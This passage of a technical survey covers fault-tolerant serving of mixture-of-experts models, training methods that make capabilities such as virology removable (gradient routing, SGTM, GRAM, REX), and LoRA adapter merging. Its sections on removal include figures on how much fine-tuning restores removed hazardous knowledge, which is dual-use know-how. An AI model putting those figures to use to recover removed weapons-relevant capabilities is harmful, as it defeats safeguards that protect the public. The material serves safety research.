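| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.534 | 0.760 | 0.791 |
| 1/2 | 0.542 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.523 | 0.584 | 0.791 |

If 32 chips share the experts, each holds 1/32 of them, or eight per layer. Losing one chip's experts lowers the average by 0.002 to 0.004. Li and colleagues conclude that a deployment of this size or larger can lose one expert chip with minimal effect on accuracy. With eight expert chips, a single failure would remove 1/8 of the experts.

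The average hides much of the damage at that point. Masking the most-used 1/8 of experts lowers the average from 0.683 to 0.663 and the GSM8K score from 0.641 to 0.540. GSM8K alone accounts for half of the drop in the average. It is also the only one of the ten benchmarks that requires the model to write out a solution. The others are multiple-choice, which hides damage, as it did in OLMo-7B.

Small differences in the table are probably noise, since the GSM8K score appears to improve when the model loses 1/64 of its experts. The undamaged model's score of 0.641 is also well below the 0.893 that DeepSeek reports for the base model with eight worked examples in the prompt, so a different test set-up might show a different drop in score.

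The "most-used" series isn't a true worst case either. Li and colleagues added up each expert number's use across all layers, then masked the same numbers in every layer. But expert 17 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 17 in the next, so the totals can hide which experts are used most in each layer. The method also doesn't look for the few experts whose loss can ruin a model, such as the ten that Su and colleagues removed from DeepSeek-R1. An operator can check the actual risk by masking each chip's set of experts on a test replica before any chip fails.

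### The case against serving with missing experts

In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to this last remedy. They write that once an expert is unreachable, later requests are "no longer executing the intended model", so the system has to restore every expert before it can safely continue.

DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 256 experts, and sends each token to eight experts per layer. If eight experts were missing from every layer and tokens otherwise used all experts equally often, the eight selected for a token in any one layer would include at least one missing expert about 23 per cent of the time. A token would then be sent to a substitute in about 13 of the 58 layers, and almost no token would avoid substitutes. The masked model therefore computes something slightly different for practically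 every token, even though its average score hardly changes.

Sun and colleagues built a system called EEP around a definition of when a running instance is valid. Three conditions must hold at the same time:

- Peer set: ranks communicate only with ranks that are active and reachable.
- Expert coverage: at least one active rank holds each expert.
- Routing: the tables that the captured graphs read match the current ranks and the current placement of experts.

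A failed rank can break all three at once. In EEP, each rank counts the signals that arrive from the others during a step. If an expected signal does not arrive within one second, the rank marks the sender as inactive and continues without it. Between steps, the system works out a new placement that covers every expert. It uses weights already on the right GPU where it can, and otherwise copies them from another GPU. If no GPU has a copy, it fetches the weights from a backup in the host computers' memory. In the experiments, this backup used about 167.5 GB on each of four machines.

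EEP preserves the model more strictly than it preserves requests. When a failure occurs, it reports any request in progress as failed and the client must send it again, whereas ReviveMoE saves the text generated so far and continues from there.

### Editing the tables behind a captured graph

A captured graph fixes memory addresses but not the numbers stored at them. EEP therefore keeps everything that may change in a routing table and a peer table, both at fixed addresses. The peer table lists the ranks and marks each as active or inactive.

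Suppose a recorded operation looks up expert 2 in the routing table and finds rank 1. Rank 1 fails, and EEP places the expert on rank 0 and overwrites the entry. At the next replay, the same operation reads the same address, finds rank 0, and sends the token there. Communication operations check the peer table in the same way and skip inactive ranks. The healthy ranks never have to record their graphs again. The extra lookups slow EEP only slightly, and in ordinary service its throughput stayed within 4.4 per cent of that of a system with fixed ranks.

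An operator can prepare an expert mask in the same way. The server stores one number per expert, normally zero, at a fixed address and adds it to that expert's selection score in every step. Changing a number to minus infinity takes effect at the next replay. The recorded graph must include this addition, so the operator has to plan for the mask before the service starts.

### Comparing the pauses

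Sun and colleagues tested EEP with DeepSeek-V3 by killing one process. The service stopped for 11 seconds and then resumed with less capacity. Meanwhile, the failed rank restarted on its own, loaded its weights and recorded its graphs. Letting it rejoin caused a second pause of 8 seconds, and throughput recovered to 95 per cent of its earlier level within 52 seconds of the failure. A full restart kept the service down for 348 seconds. In separate measurements, the pause for rejoining was 4 seconds for one rank and 15 seconds for eight or sixteen.

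LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) describes the open-source version, tested with DeepSeek V3.2 on 32 GPUs. The operators added 256 redundant experts per layer, which gave each GPU 16 places for experts. The system can tolerate at most 16 GPU failures, because the 16 remaining GPUs then have exactly 256 places, enough for one copy of each expert. The interruption lasted 6.2 to 6.8 seconds however many GPUs failed. Throughput afterwards was 5,552 tokens per second with one GPU lost and 2,825 with 16 lost.

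This much redundancy uses a lot of memory. Zhang and colleagues put the weights of one DeepSeek-R1 expert at roughly 2.5 GB. At that size, 256 extra copies take 640 GB, or 20 GB on each of 32 GPUs. That memory would otherwise be available for KV caches.

ReviveMoE and EEP both interrupt service for about ten seconds after a failure. EEP's improvement over a restart looks much larger mainly because its restart took 348 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for ReviveMoE's. The restart times are not comparable because ReviveMoE's restart began with containers running and graphs partly compiled, while EEP's repeated the whole start-up, and the two tests used different hardware.

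Masking was also no faster for Huawei than using redundant copies. It saved time only over loading experts from disk, and EEP avoids most of that delay by keeping a backup in host memory. An operator who has room for such a backup therefore has little reason to serve with missing experts. Without one, the operator has to choose between an outage of about 53 seconds and a slightly changed model.

This choice reflects a disagreement about what counts as the same model. Li and colleagues accept a reduced set of experts if test scores hold up, but the tests can miss rare failures and the loss of abilities they do not cover. Sun and colleagues require every expert to be reachable, even if losing it would make no measurable difference. Their rule is easier to check while the service is running, because the system only has to compare two lists.

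The rule causes trouble if an operator wants to remove an expert. If the operator deletes the expert's weights from a GPU, EEP's repair process would treat the gap as damage and restore the expert from another copy or from the backup. The operator would have to either mask the expert in the router, or remove it from the list of required experts and delete every copy. Either method removes a whole ability only if that ability is confined to the masked or deleted experts, which developers have to arrange in training.

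The pause can be much shorter. Zhang and colleagues' system, Tarragon, runs attention and experts on separate GPUs that exchange data pairwise, so a failure does not break up a whole communication group. It also keeps idle copies of experts in spare memory. An expert's output depends only on its weights and the vector it receives, so when one stops responding, the attention GPU can send the same vector to a copy and get the same result. In tests with Mixtral-8x7B on 16 GPUs, Tarragon reduced the pause from about 64 seconds to 0.3 seconds for a failed expert GPU and 0.4 seconds for a failed attention GPU. Mixtral has only 8 experts per layer, so the result may not carry over to models with hundreds of experts per layer. Li and colleagues also consider pairwise communication too slow for Huawei's chips.

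### Moving experts on purpose

Operators also move experts when nothing has failed, for example to release GPUs at night. In that case, they can prepare the new layout while the old one is still serving. Alroy and colleagues explain that vLLM removes ranks by reversing the order of the steps it uses to add them. The server first moves all experts onto the ranks that will stay and only then switches to the smaller group.

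The ranks must all switch between the same two steps, which is difficult because they do not all receive the instruction at the same moment. If some ranks stopped to reconfigure while others had already begun another step, each group would wait for the other forever. In vLLM, the ranks that arrive early wait at a barrier for a limited time. If any rank has not arrived by then, they run one more step with the others, and then all ranks wait at a second barrier with no time limit.

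vLLM discards its captured graphs at the switch and records new ones. Feng and colleagues found that this recording alone took 25 to 82 seconds in the configurations they tested. Their system, FastEEP, avoids it by separating a GPU's virtual addresses, which programs use, from the physical memory behind them. When a rank goes to sleep, FastEEP releases the physical memory but reserves the virtual addresses. When the rank wakes, FastEEP assigns it new physical memory at the old addresses and restores the contents, so the old graph still works. The expert placement, the set of active ranks and the communication group all change together at one point between steps.

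Across six models and several changes of size, FastEEP took 4.2 to 13.4 seconds, while a restart took 126 to 293 seconds. vLLM's method took 36.4 to 92.0 seconds on the four models that it could resize. While serving real requests, FastEEP produced no output for 4.2 seconds when it shrank from eight GPUs to four, and for 7.3 seconds when it grew back. The gaps in vLLM were 31 and 44 seconds. FastEEP's gaps are about as long as the whole resize, so users still notice the change.

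*ElasticMoE* (Singh, 2025) also moves experts by remapping virtual memory and is designed to avoid any downtime. It too is meant for planned changes, where the weights to be moved are still intact.

### Faults that these systems do not notice

ReviveMoE and EEP both start repairs when a rank visibly stops working. ReviveMoE handles the failure of a single chip, but does not yet handle the loss of several machines, or chips that slow down without failing. EEP can handle the loss of many ranks at once, but it does not detect slowdowns that stay within its one-second limit. Neither handles a network fault that splits the cluster.

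Both systems also miss silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as a hardware fault in which a processor returns wrong results without any sign of a problem. A chip with this fault still sends heartbeats and delivers its experts' outputs on time, so it passes all of EEP's validity conditions.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in running language models. Average accuracy on mathematics and coding tasks fell by up to about 5 percentage points, depending on where and when the flip occurred. Most flips had little effect, but flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number, which changes the number's size enormously, reduced one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0 to 62.8 per cent.

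A mixture-of-experts model withstood flipped bits in its stored weights better than a smaller model from the same family that had no experts. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its experts were active in the tests, so many faults fell in weights that the model did not use. However, a single error in the router could send tokens to the wrong experts and severely degrade the output. The router holds less than 0.1 per cent of the weights, so such errors should be rare.

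Huang and colleagues propose two checks that need little extra computation. One generates the first token of every answer twice and compares the results. In their tests, it caught 82 per cent of the harmful calculation errors and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4 per cent. The other adds up the rows of a matrix before and after a multiplication and tests whether the sums agree. Both checks compare two calculations that use the same stored weights, so they can miss a weight that was wrong before the calculations began.

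If EEP replaces a lost expert by copying it from another GPU, it also copies any corrupted weights. An operator who suspects corruption can reload the expert from the original file instead, or first compare a checksum of the copy in GPU memory with one computed from that file.

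## Training a model so that a capability can be removed later

A developer can choose during training which parts of a network an operator can later switch off. This allows the same network to run at several sizes. *REDS* (2023) describes networks for small devices whose spare power and computing time vary. The developer ranks the neurons by importance and stores them in that order, so that each smaller network is the first part of the next larger one. To shrink the network, the device stops earlier in this order, without loading anything new. On an Arduino microcontroller, a two-layer network changed size in under 40 microseconds.

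Removing neurons by rank makes a network somewhat worse at everything. To remove one ability and keep the rest, the developer has to train the network so that the ability is located in a known part of it.

Developers usually want a capability to be removable because some knowledge is dual-use. A laboratory developing vaccines needs virology, and so does someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so a developer might offer one capability profile (the set of abilities left on in one configuration) to the laboratory and another to the public. The most direct method is data filtering, which means training a second model from scratch on the same text without the virology. The second model has little hidden virology for an attacker to recover, but five profiles require five training runs and five deployments. Researchers use filtered models as the standard and try to match them with a single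 training run.

### One expert for each kind of text

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues built a language model whose experts an operator can remove. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight experts, one for each source of text, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. During training, a document's label determined which expert processed it, so the legal expert learned only from court opinions.

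Gururangan and colleagues then tested a small model on each domain. Perplexity averaged 18.2 with all the experts, 28.5 with that domain's expert disabled, and 30.6 when the model was retrained from scratch on other text in place of the domain's. Disabling the expert therefore raised perplexity about 83 per cent as much as never training on the domain's text. However, text from all eight domains had also trained the attention layers and the token vectors, which stay in the model, so they give no guarantee that the model has forgotten the removed text.

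*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with a model trained on public text. Each owner of private text copies the model's feed-forward blocks and trains only this copy and one row of the router. The public model's feed-forward blocks and attention layers stay frozen. Because every copy learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the developer can later combine the copies into one mixture-of-experts model without training them together. With copies trained on several private collections, the combined model scored on average 41 per cent higher than the public model across 31 tasks.

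Each owner's text affects only that owner's expert and router row, so deleting both removes all of the text's influence. This is useful when the licence to a publisher's text expires. It protects less well against dangerous knowledge, because it only guarantees removing the influence of particular documents, and the model may have learned the same ability from other text. If the public training text also explains how a virus infects cells, the model can still explain it after the operator removes the expert trained on private virology text.

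### Controlling which weights a text can change

Gradient routing also works inside a single network and tolerates imperfect labels. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight so that the model predicts the text better. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these gradients depending on the text. For an activation a, the network computes

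a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop passes the value on unchanged but lets no gradient back through. Whether the mask m is 0 or 1, a′ equals a, so the model's output stays the same. With m = 0, the text cannot change the weights that produced the activation. A developer can thus let virology text train only a chosen group of neurons, and delete those neurons later.

Labelling a small part of the relevant text can be enough. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Unrouted tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. The researchers call this absorption. Once the model has learned a useful feature in one place from labelled text, it also uses that feature for similar unlabelled text. The feature already reduces the prediction error, so there is little pressure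 to learn it again elsewhere.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model. Its loss, or average prediction error, rose by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, and the researchers had to repair it with brief training on web text. After that repair and further training on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The method removed knowledge of virology more thoroughly than other knowledge, but deleting the neurons from a running model would have broken it until it was retrained.

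*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the training to avoid such damage. Its method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), sets the removable weights to zero when the model processes text labelled as general, so the remaining weights learn to work without them. For text labelled as unwanted, the method calculates all gradients normally and then discards those for the weights that will stay. Text without a clear label updates all the weights.

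The test model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. One of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer were set aside for biology. After ablation, the model predicted biology articles less well than a model trained without them, and even less well than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Many articles outside biology contain some biology, and absorption had apparently put part of that knowledge in the removable weights. On general topics, the model performed about as well as one trained normally with 5 per cent less compute.

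Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to restore the ability. The ablated model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens to match an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on an unwanted subject, needed only 13 million. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two thirds of that amount to undo the ablation and less than a tenth to undo RMU.

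### GRAM: a core with removable modules

These methods offer one removable part, or experts that share little. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is meant to provide many capability profiles from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules to each feed-forward block, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

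h(out) = Σ m(i) × E(i)(h(in)), summed over the core and all modules

E(1) is the core, a feed-forward block of normal size, and the other E(i) are the modules. Each indicator m(i) is 1 if E(i) is on and 0 if it is off, and m(1) is always 1. The operator sets the indicators, as GRAM has no router that chooses modules token by token. A model with four modules has 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, each of which may need its own tests.

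During training, the label of each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core; with probability p(cr), also one random module | All parts that run |
| Text on restricted subject i | Core and module i | Module i always; core with probability p(as) |

The "core" includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention layers. The second probability, p(as), which Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread, determines how strictly training isolates a subject. Labelled virology text never changes the core when p(as) is 0 and always changes it when p(as) is 1. At 1, the model learns virology better but retains more of it after the operator switches off the module.

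The other probability, p(cr) or core robustness, prepares the core for different profiles. If it is 0, the modules never see general text and can disrupt the model's performance on it when they are on. If it is 1, the core always trains with a module and performs badly alone. In tests on children's stories, values from 0.4 to 0.8 gave about the same general performance with and without a module.

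In GRAM's main experiment, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half of the virology batches also trained the weights that stay in the public version. Unlike FlexOlmo, GRAM cannot guarantee that removing a module removes all influence of the text, and the evidence for GRAM comes from measurements.

### Measuring what remains

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into the amount of training that an ordinary model would need to reach it. They train a baseline on all the text and fit a curve to its loss on each subject:

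L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss:

s(L) = (A / L)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and reaches a loss of 2.0 on virology, passing 2.3 at step 40,000. A model with a loss of 2.3 on virology has a compute ratio of 0.4, because the baseline reached that loss after 40% of its training. The ratio should be close to or above 1 on subjects that a profile keeps, and low on subjects that it removes. It does not fall to 0 even in a filtered model, because the model still learns grammar and common words from general text, and these help it predict virology papers.

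A low ratio may only mean that the model's output no longer reveals knowledge it still contains. The team checks for this by briefly training the model on the removed subject, which is called elicitation fine-tuning, and measuring the ratio again. The following table gives the results for small models trained on synthetic children's stories, where the subjects were four story topics, such as alien encounters.

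| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A LoRA branch is an adapter trained on one topic and attached to a model trained only on general text. MaxEnt trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted topic as uncertain as possible, and elicitation undid nearly all of its effect. DEMix did as badly on the topics it was supposed to keep as on the removed ones, so its low scores on removed topics don't count as a success. It has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the text.

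### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and program code. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. The text for the first three was papers, and the Lisp code stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared five profiles, one with general knowledge only and four that each added one restricted subject.

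GRAM performed about the same as the separately filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and was similarly resistant to elicitation. Filtering required five times as much training compute. GRAM used no more compute than the baseline, though its four modules increased the number of weights a server has to store by about a quarter. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect after elicitation.

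The elicitation test was mild. It used about half a million tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3 per cent of the amount used in training, although it could repeat them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could partly restore the subject, even in a filtered model.

LoRA branches did about as well as GRAM in these tests, and they are simpler, since the developer trains the base model in the ordinary way. The main difference appeared when the added parts for all four subjects were on at once. GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same, but the LoRA adapters interfered with one another. It is unclear why GRAM's modules combine better. The form of the added parts does not seem to explain the difference, since each method gave much the same results when the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters or the branches as small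 feed-forward blocks.

An operator can also turn a subject down without turning it off. Replacing a module's indicator with a number t between 0 and 1 gives

h(out) = core + t × module

As t increased from 0 to 1, performance on the subject rose steadily to the baseline's level, and performance on general text hardly changed. Because t multiplies a module's output and doesn't change the weights, a server could in principle use a different t for each request in a batch.

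### When half the labels are missing

Labelling trillions of tokens by subject is expensive and error-prone. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues deleted half the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA branches treated the unlabelled text as general, so the base model learned restricted subjects from it. GRAM kept all its modules active on unlabelled text and trained them along with the core.

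With every restricted subject switched off, GRAM's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA branches. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 and the other two methods' was 0.99. The team attributes GRAM's lower ratio on the restricted subjects to absorption, as in the earlier work on gradient routing, but did not test that explanation directly. For the method to work well in this setting, they had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size.

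Shilov and colleagues had measured the same effect in another way, by training SGTM models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the ablated model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leak into the remaining weights was therefore equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text. It shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

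In both experiments, the researchers chose which texts to leave unlabelled, so the unlabelled texts closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, such as a laboratory protocol in a forum post, and absorption might work less well on those. The Wikipedia experiment, which had natural labelling errors, is some evidence that absorption does not depend on this resemblance.

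### How far the results extend

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping general knowledge and virology and removing the other three subjects. Larger filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results were close to theirs at each size. This is probably because a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns facts that appear only in specialist papers.

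The evidence is weaker for the two largest model sizes, which each had only one training run. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the team attributes to a change in how it combined gradients from different batches. A dotted line on the team's chart shows their guess at the correct value. Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to that size.

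The most serious gap is post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Every GRAM result comes from a model trained only to predict text, and the team does not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. The core may come to rely on the modules if they are all on during post-training, or learn some of the restricted subjects itself if they are off. The results also measure only prediction loss. Roland and colleagues note that loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks, but they did not test whether a model without its virology module gives less help with a dangerous experiment.

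### REX: moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be part of training from the start, so it can't be applied to existing models. REX starts from a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested REX on three open models with at least 26 billion parameters, using texts on biosecurity and cybersecurity to represent the knowledge to remove.

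The first step is expert expansion. For every expert, the developer calculates the difference between how often the router picks it for hazardous text and for general text. The eight experts in each layer with the largest difference, called the sources, are each copied, along with their rows in the router, to create eight new target experts. The developer then scales down the sources' weights, by half in the biology test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so that the sources compete less with their copies. Setting the weights to zero would have severely damaged the model's general abilities.

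Further training then separates the two kinds of knowledge. Hazardous text updates only the target experts, and general text updates only the original ones. Both update the router, while the attention layers stay fixed. For general text, the developer also masks the target experts before the router selects experts, so the original experts learn to process that text without them.

Two additional terms in the training objective guide the router. Let z be the average share of the router's weight that goes to target experts. The first term is

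on hazardous text: λ(h) × max(0, τ(h) − z)

on general text: λ(s) × max(0, z − τ(s))

where each λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the Qwen tests, τ(h) was 0.75 and τ(s) was 0.02, so the model incurred a penalty whenever target experts received less than 75 per cent of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2 per cent on general text. The second term applies to general text only:

max(0, δ − (s(K) − h(max)))

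s(K) is the lowest score among the original experts that the router would select, and h(max) is the highest score of any target expert. The penalty is zero once every target expert scores at least δ below s(K), with δ set to 0.1. This second term is necessary because the router can select a target expert but give it very little weight, which the first term would barely penalize.

"Relocating" knowledge, the paper's term, is a loose description of what happens. In four of the six tests, including the one on Qwen and biology, the target experts had a learning rate of zero, so they stayed as they were when copied, apart from a little added noise. In those tests, hazardous text trained only the router, and the separation came from weakening the original experts and redirecting the router.

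Next, the developer temporarily removes the target experts. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and attention layers, and a light round of RMU suppresses part of it. The developer then puts the target experts back and fine-tunes the complete model on ordinary instructions.

All of these steps happen during training, so at delivery the developer only has to decide which experts to include. Authorised users get the complete model, and the public gets one without the target experts and their router rows. Jin and colleagues also compared deleting the target experts with masking them before selection. In the two cases they tested both ways, the scores were within half a percentage point of each other. An operator who keeps the weights private could therefore use masking to serve both versions from one deployment, but a developer who publishes the weights has to delete the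 experts.

### How much of the removal lasts

WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons. Guessing gives 25 per cent. Before the final fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8 per cent with its target experts and 32.4 per cent without them, a fall of 48.4 points. Removing them lowered its MMLU score by only 2.9 points.

The 48.4 points depend on both the removal and the cleanup. Before the cleanup, removing the target experts lowered the score only from 81.8 to 62.9 per cent. It still mattered which experts were removed. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the target experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9 per cent on average.

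To test whether the removal lasts, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with no life-science material. The table shows the WMDP-Bio scores.

| Version of the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU, the best of nine unlearning baselines | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| REX's cleanup alone | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| REX, fine-tuned without its target experts | 32.4 | 63.0 |
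| REX, fine-tuned with its target experts, then separated | 32.4 | 42.8 |

After unlearning, most of the knowledge came back even though the new text did not teach it. The two REX versions started from the same weights and ended 20 points apart. When the target experts were present, the router sent them most of the biology-related text, so the changes occurred in those experts and were removed with them.

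This protects a developer who fine-tunes before publishing the model. Someone who downloads the model has no target experts to attach, so their situation is closer to the fourth row. There, the score returned almost exactly to the 62.9 per cent the model had before the cleanup. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, ending at 64.6 per cent compared with 64.3 before its cleanup. Gemma 4 kept more of the effect, ending at 55.7 compared with 70.2 before. On two of the three models, ordinary fine-tuning cancelled the cleanup and left only the effect of removing the experts.

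The same test gives little evidence about whether someone could deliberately restore the knowledge. The GRAM and SGTM teams fine-tuned on biology in their elicitation tests, but Jin and colleagues did not. REX has the advantage of results on large models after instruction training, but its resistance to deliberate relearning is unknown.

### When harmful and useful knowledge overlap

All these methods assume that a developer can separate the knowledge to remove from the rest. The main objection, which Cloud and colleagues discuss themselves, is that much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the dangerous part may unavoidably damage the useful part. They claim only that gradient routing might achieve a better balance than filtering between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge.

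REX's results show what the damage looks like. Jin and colleagues split MMLU into subjects close to the removed knowledge and all the others. For biosecurity, the close subjects were ten in biology and health, and for cybersecurity they were four in computer science. The scores are for Qwen3.5, in per cent:

| Subjects | Original | Experts removed, after cleanup | Public version after fine-tuning |
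|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| All others (biosecurity test) | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Computer science | 81.8 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| All others (cybersecurity test) | 82.5 | 81.4 | 81.8 |

The public model would give a student noticeably worse answers about anatomy or genetics. This is hard to see in the overall MMLU score, because biology and health make up only 15 per cent of the questions.

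The training text may be at fault, or the two kinds of knowledge may be inseparable. If the biosecurity texts contain a great deal of ordinary biology, REX will treat that as hazardous too, and a narrower selection might spare more of it. However, a comparison on Intern-S2 suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. When the researchers applied only the cleanup to the original model, its WMDP-Bio score fell to 33.3 per cent and its score in biology and health stayed at 85.8. Ordinary fine-tuning then brought WMDP-Bio back to 81.0, which shows that the cleanup had only suppressed the hazardous knowledge, not removed it.

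The results from SGTM give some support to the claim of a better balance. The Wikipedia model did better on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained without those subjects, even though it knew less biology. But the researchers removed all of biology, which is much easier to define than the dangerous part of it.

Disabling a separate expert can also remove more than necessary. In DEMix, disabling the expert for general web text raised perplexity on such text to 27.3, whereas a model never trained on web text reached 25.4. News text showed the same pattern. A model trained without web text apparently learns from other sources much of the content they share with web text. If web text is included, its expert learns that content, and disabling the expert removes it.

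GRAM answers the objection by restricting knowledge instead of destroying it. If virology is a module, the operator can include too much in it rather than too little, because they can still switch it on for a vaccine laboratory. People without permission, such as students and doctors whom nobody has checked, then lose the useful knowledge that overlaps with the dangerous knowledge. If the model's weights are published, nobody can grant permission, so everyone loses it.

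Some abilities may have no boundary in the training data. Virology texts can be labeled because the field has its own journals and vocabulary, but persuasion and long-term planning appear in novels, news reports, emails and code. A developer who wanted to route such an ability into a module would first have to decide which of those texts teach it. Cloud and colleagues also note that many different training goals can reinforce the same ability.

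Finally, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A model without virology knowledge may still be able to read a virology paper and reason about it, using abilities that nobody wants to remove. Earlier researchers found that models trained on filtered data are vulnerable to this. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM and recommend combining removal with other safeguards.

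## Swapping adapters while the base model keeps running

Anyone who has a finished model's weights can train an adapter for it, whereas a developer has to plan for removable modules while training the model. An operator can then attach the adapter to a running server, swap it for another or detach it while the base model keeps serving requests.

### Two thin matrices

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made from two smaller matrices, A and B. For an input vector x, the layer computes

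h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. A condenses the input into r numbers, and B expands them into a vector of the layer's output size. Training adjusts only A and B. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scale, which this formula leaves out.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, about 0.4 per cent as many as the full matrix. But the adapter is less flexible than full retraining, because its correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions.

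In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of the adapters changed all seven large matrices in each transformer block. The median adapter file for a model with 8 billion parameters was 160 MiB and would take up about half of that on the chip, where servers store numbers at lower precision. The base model needs about 16 GB.

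### Merging an adapter into the weights

An operator can compute W + BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but every request to it gets the adapted behaviour. Offering 20 adapters this way requires 20 copies of the model, or a server that repeatedly merges and unmerges them.

Unmerging by subtraction does not always restore the original weights. Suppose the storage format keeps three significant digits, a weight is 0.998 and the adapter adds 0.004. The server stores the sum, 1.002, as 1.00. Subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996 instead of 0.998. Such errors arise when the merged value is larger than the original and falls in a range where the format's steps are coarser. A weight much smaller than the adapter's correction can lose most of its digits. Restoring an untouched copy of the weights avoids the problem, but the operator has to store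 that copy.

Merging can also destroy much of the adapter. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this with a small adapter for Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. Half of the adapter's changes were smaller than 1.5 per cent of the gap between neighbouring values in the 16-bit format, so most weights rounded back to their original values. About a third of the update, by overall size, survived. In Nvidia's compressed release of the same model, which stores weights in 8 and 4 bits, only 7 per cent survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

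In such a case, the server reports a successful merge but keeps running something close to the old model. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) gives two examples, both merges into 4-bit models that used the stored values closest to the exact sum. The merged models scored 75.6 and 74.4 per cent on tests, within the margin of error of the 74.0 and 73.9 per cent scored without any adapter.

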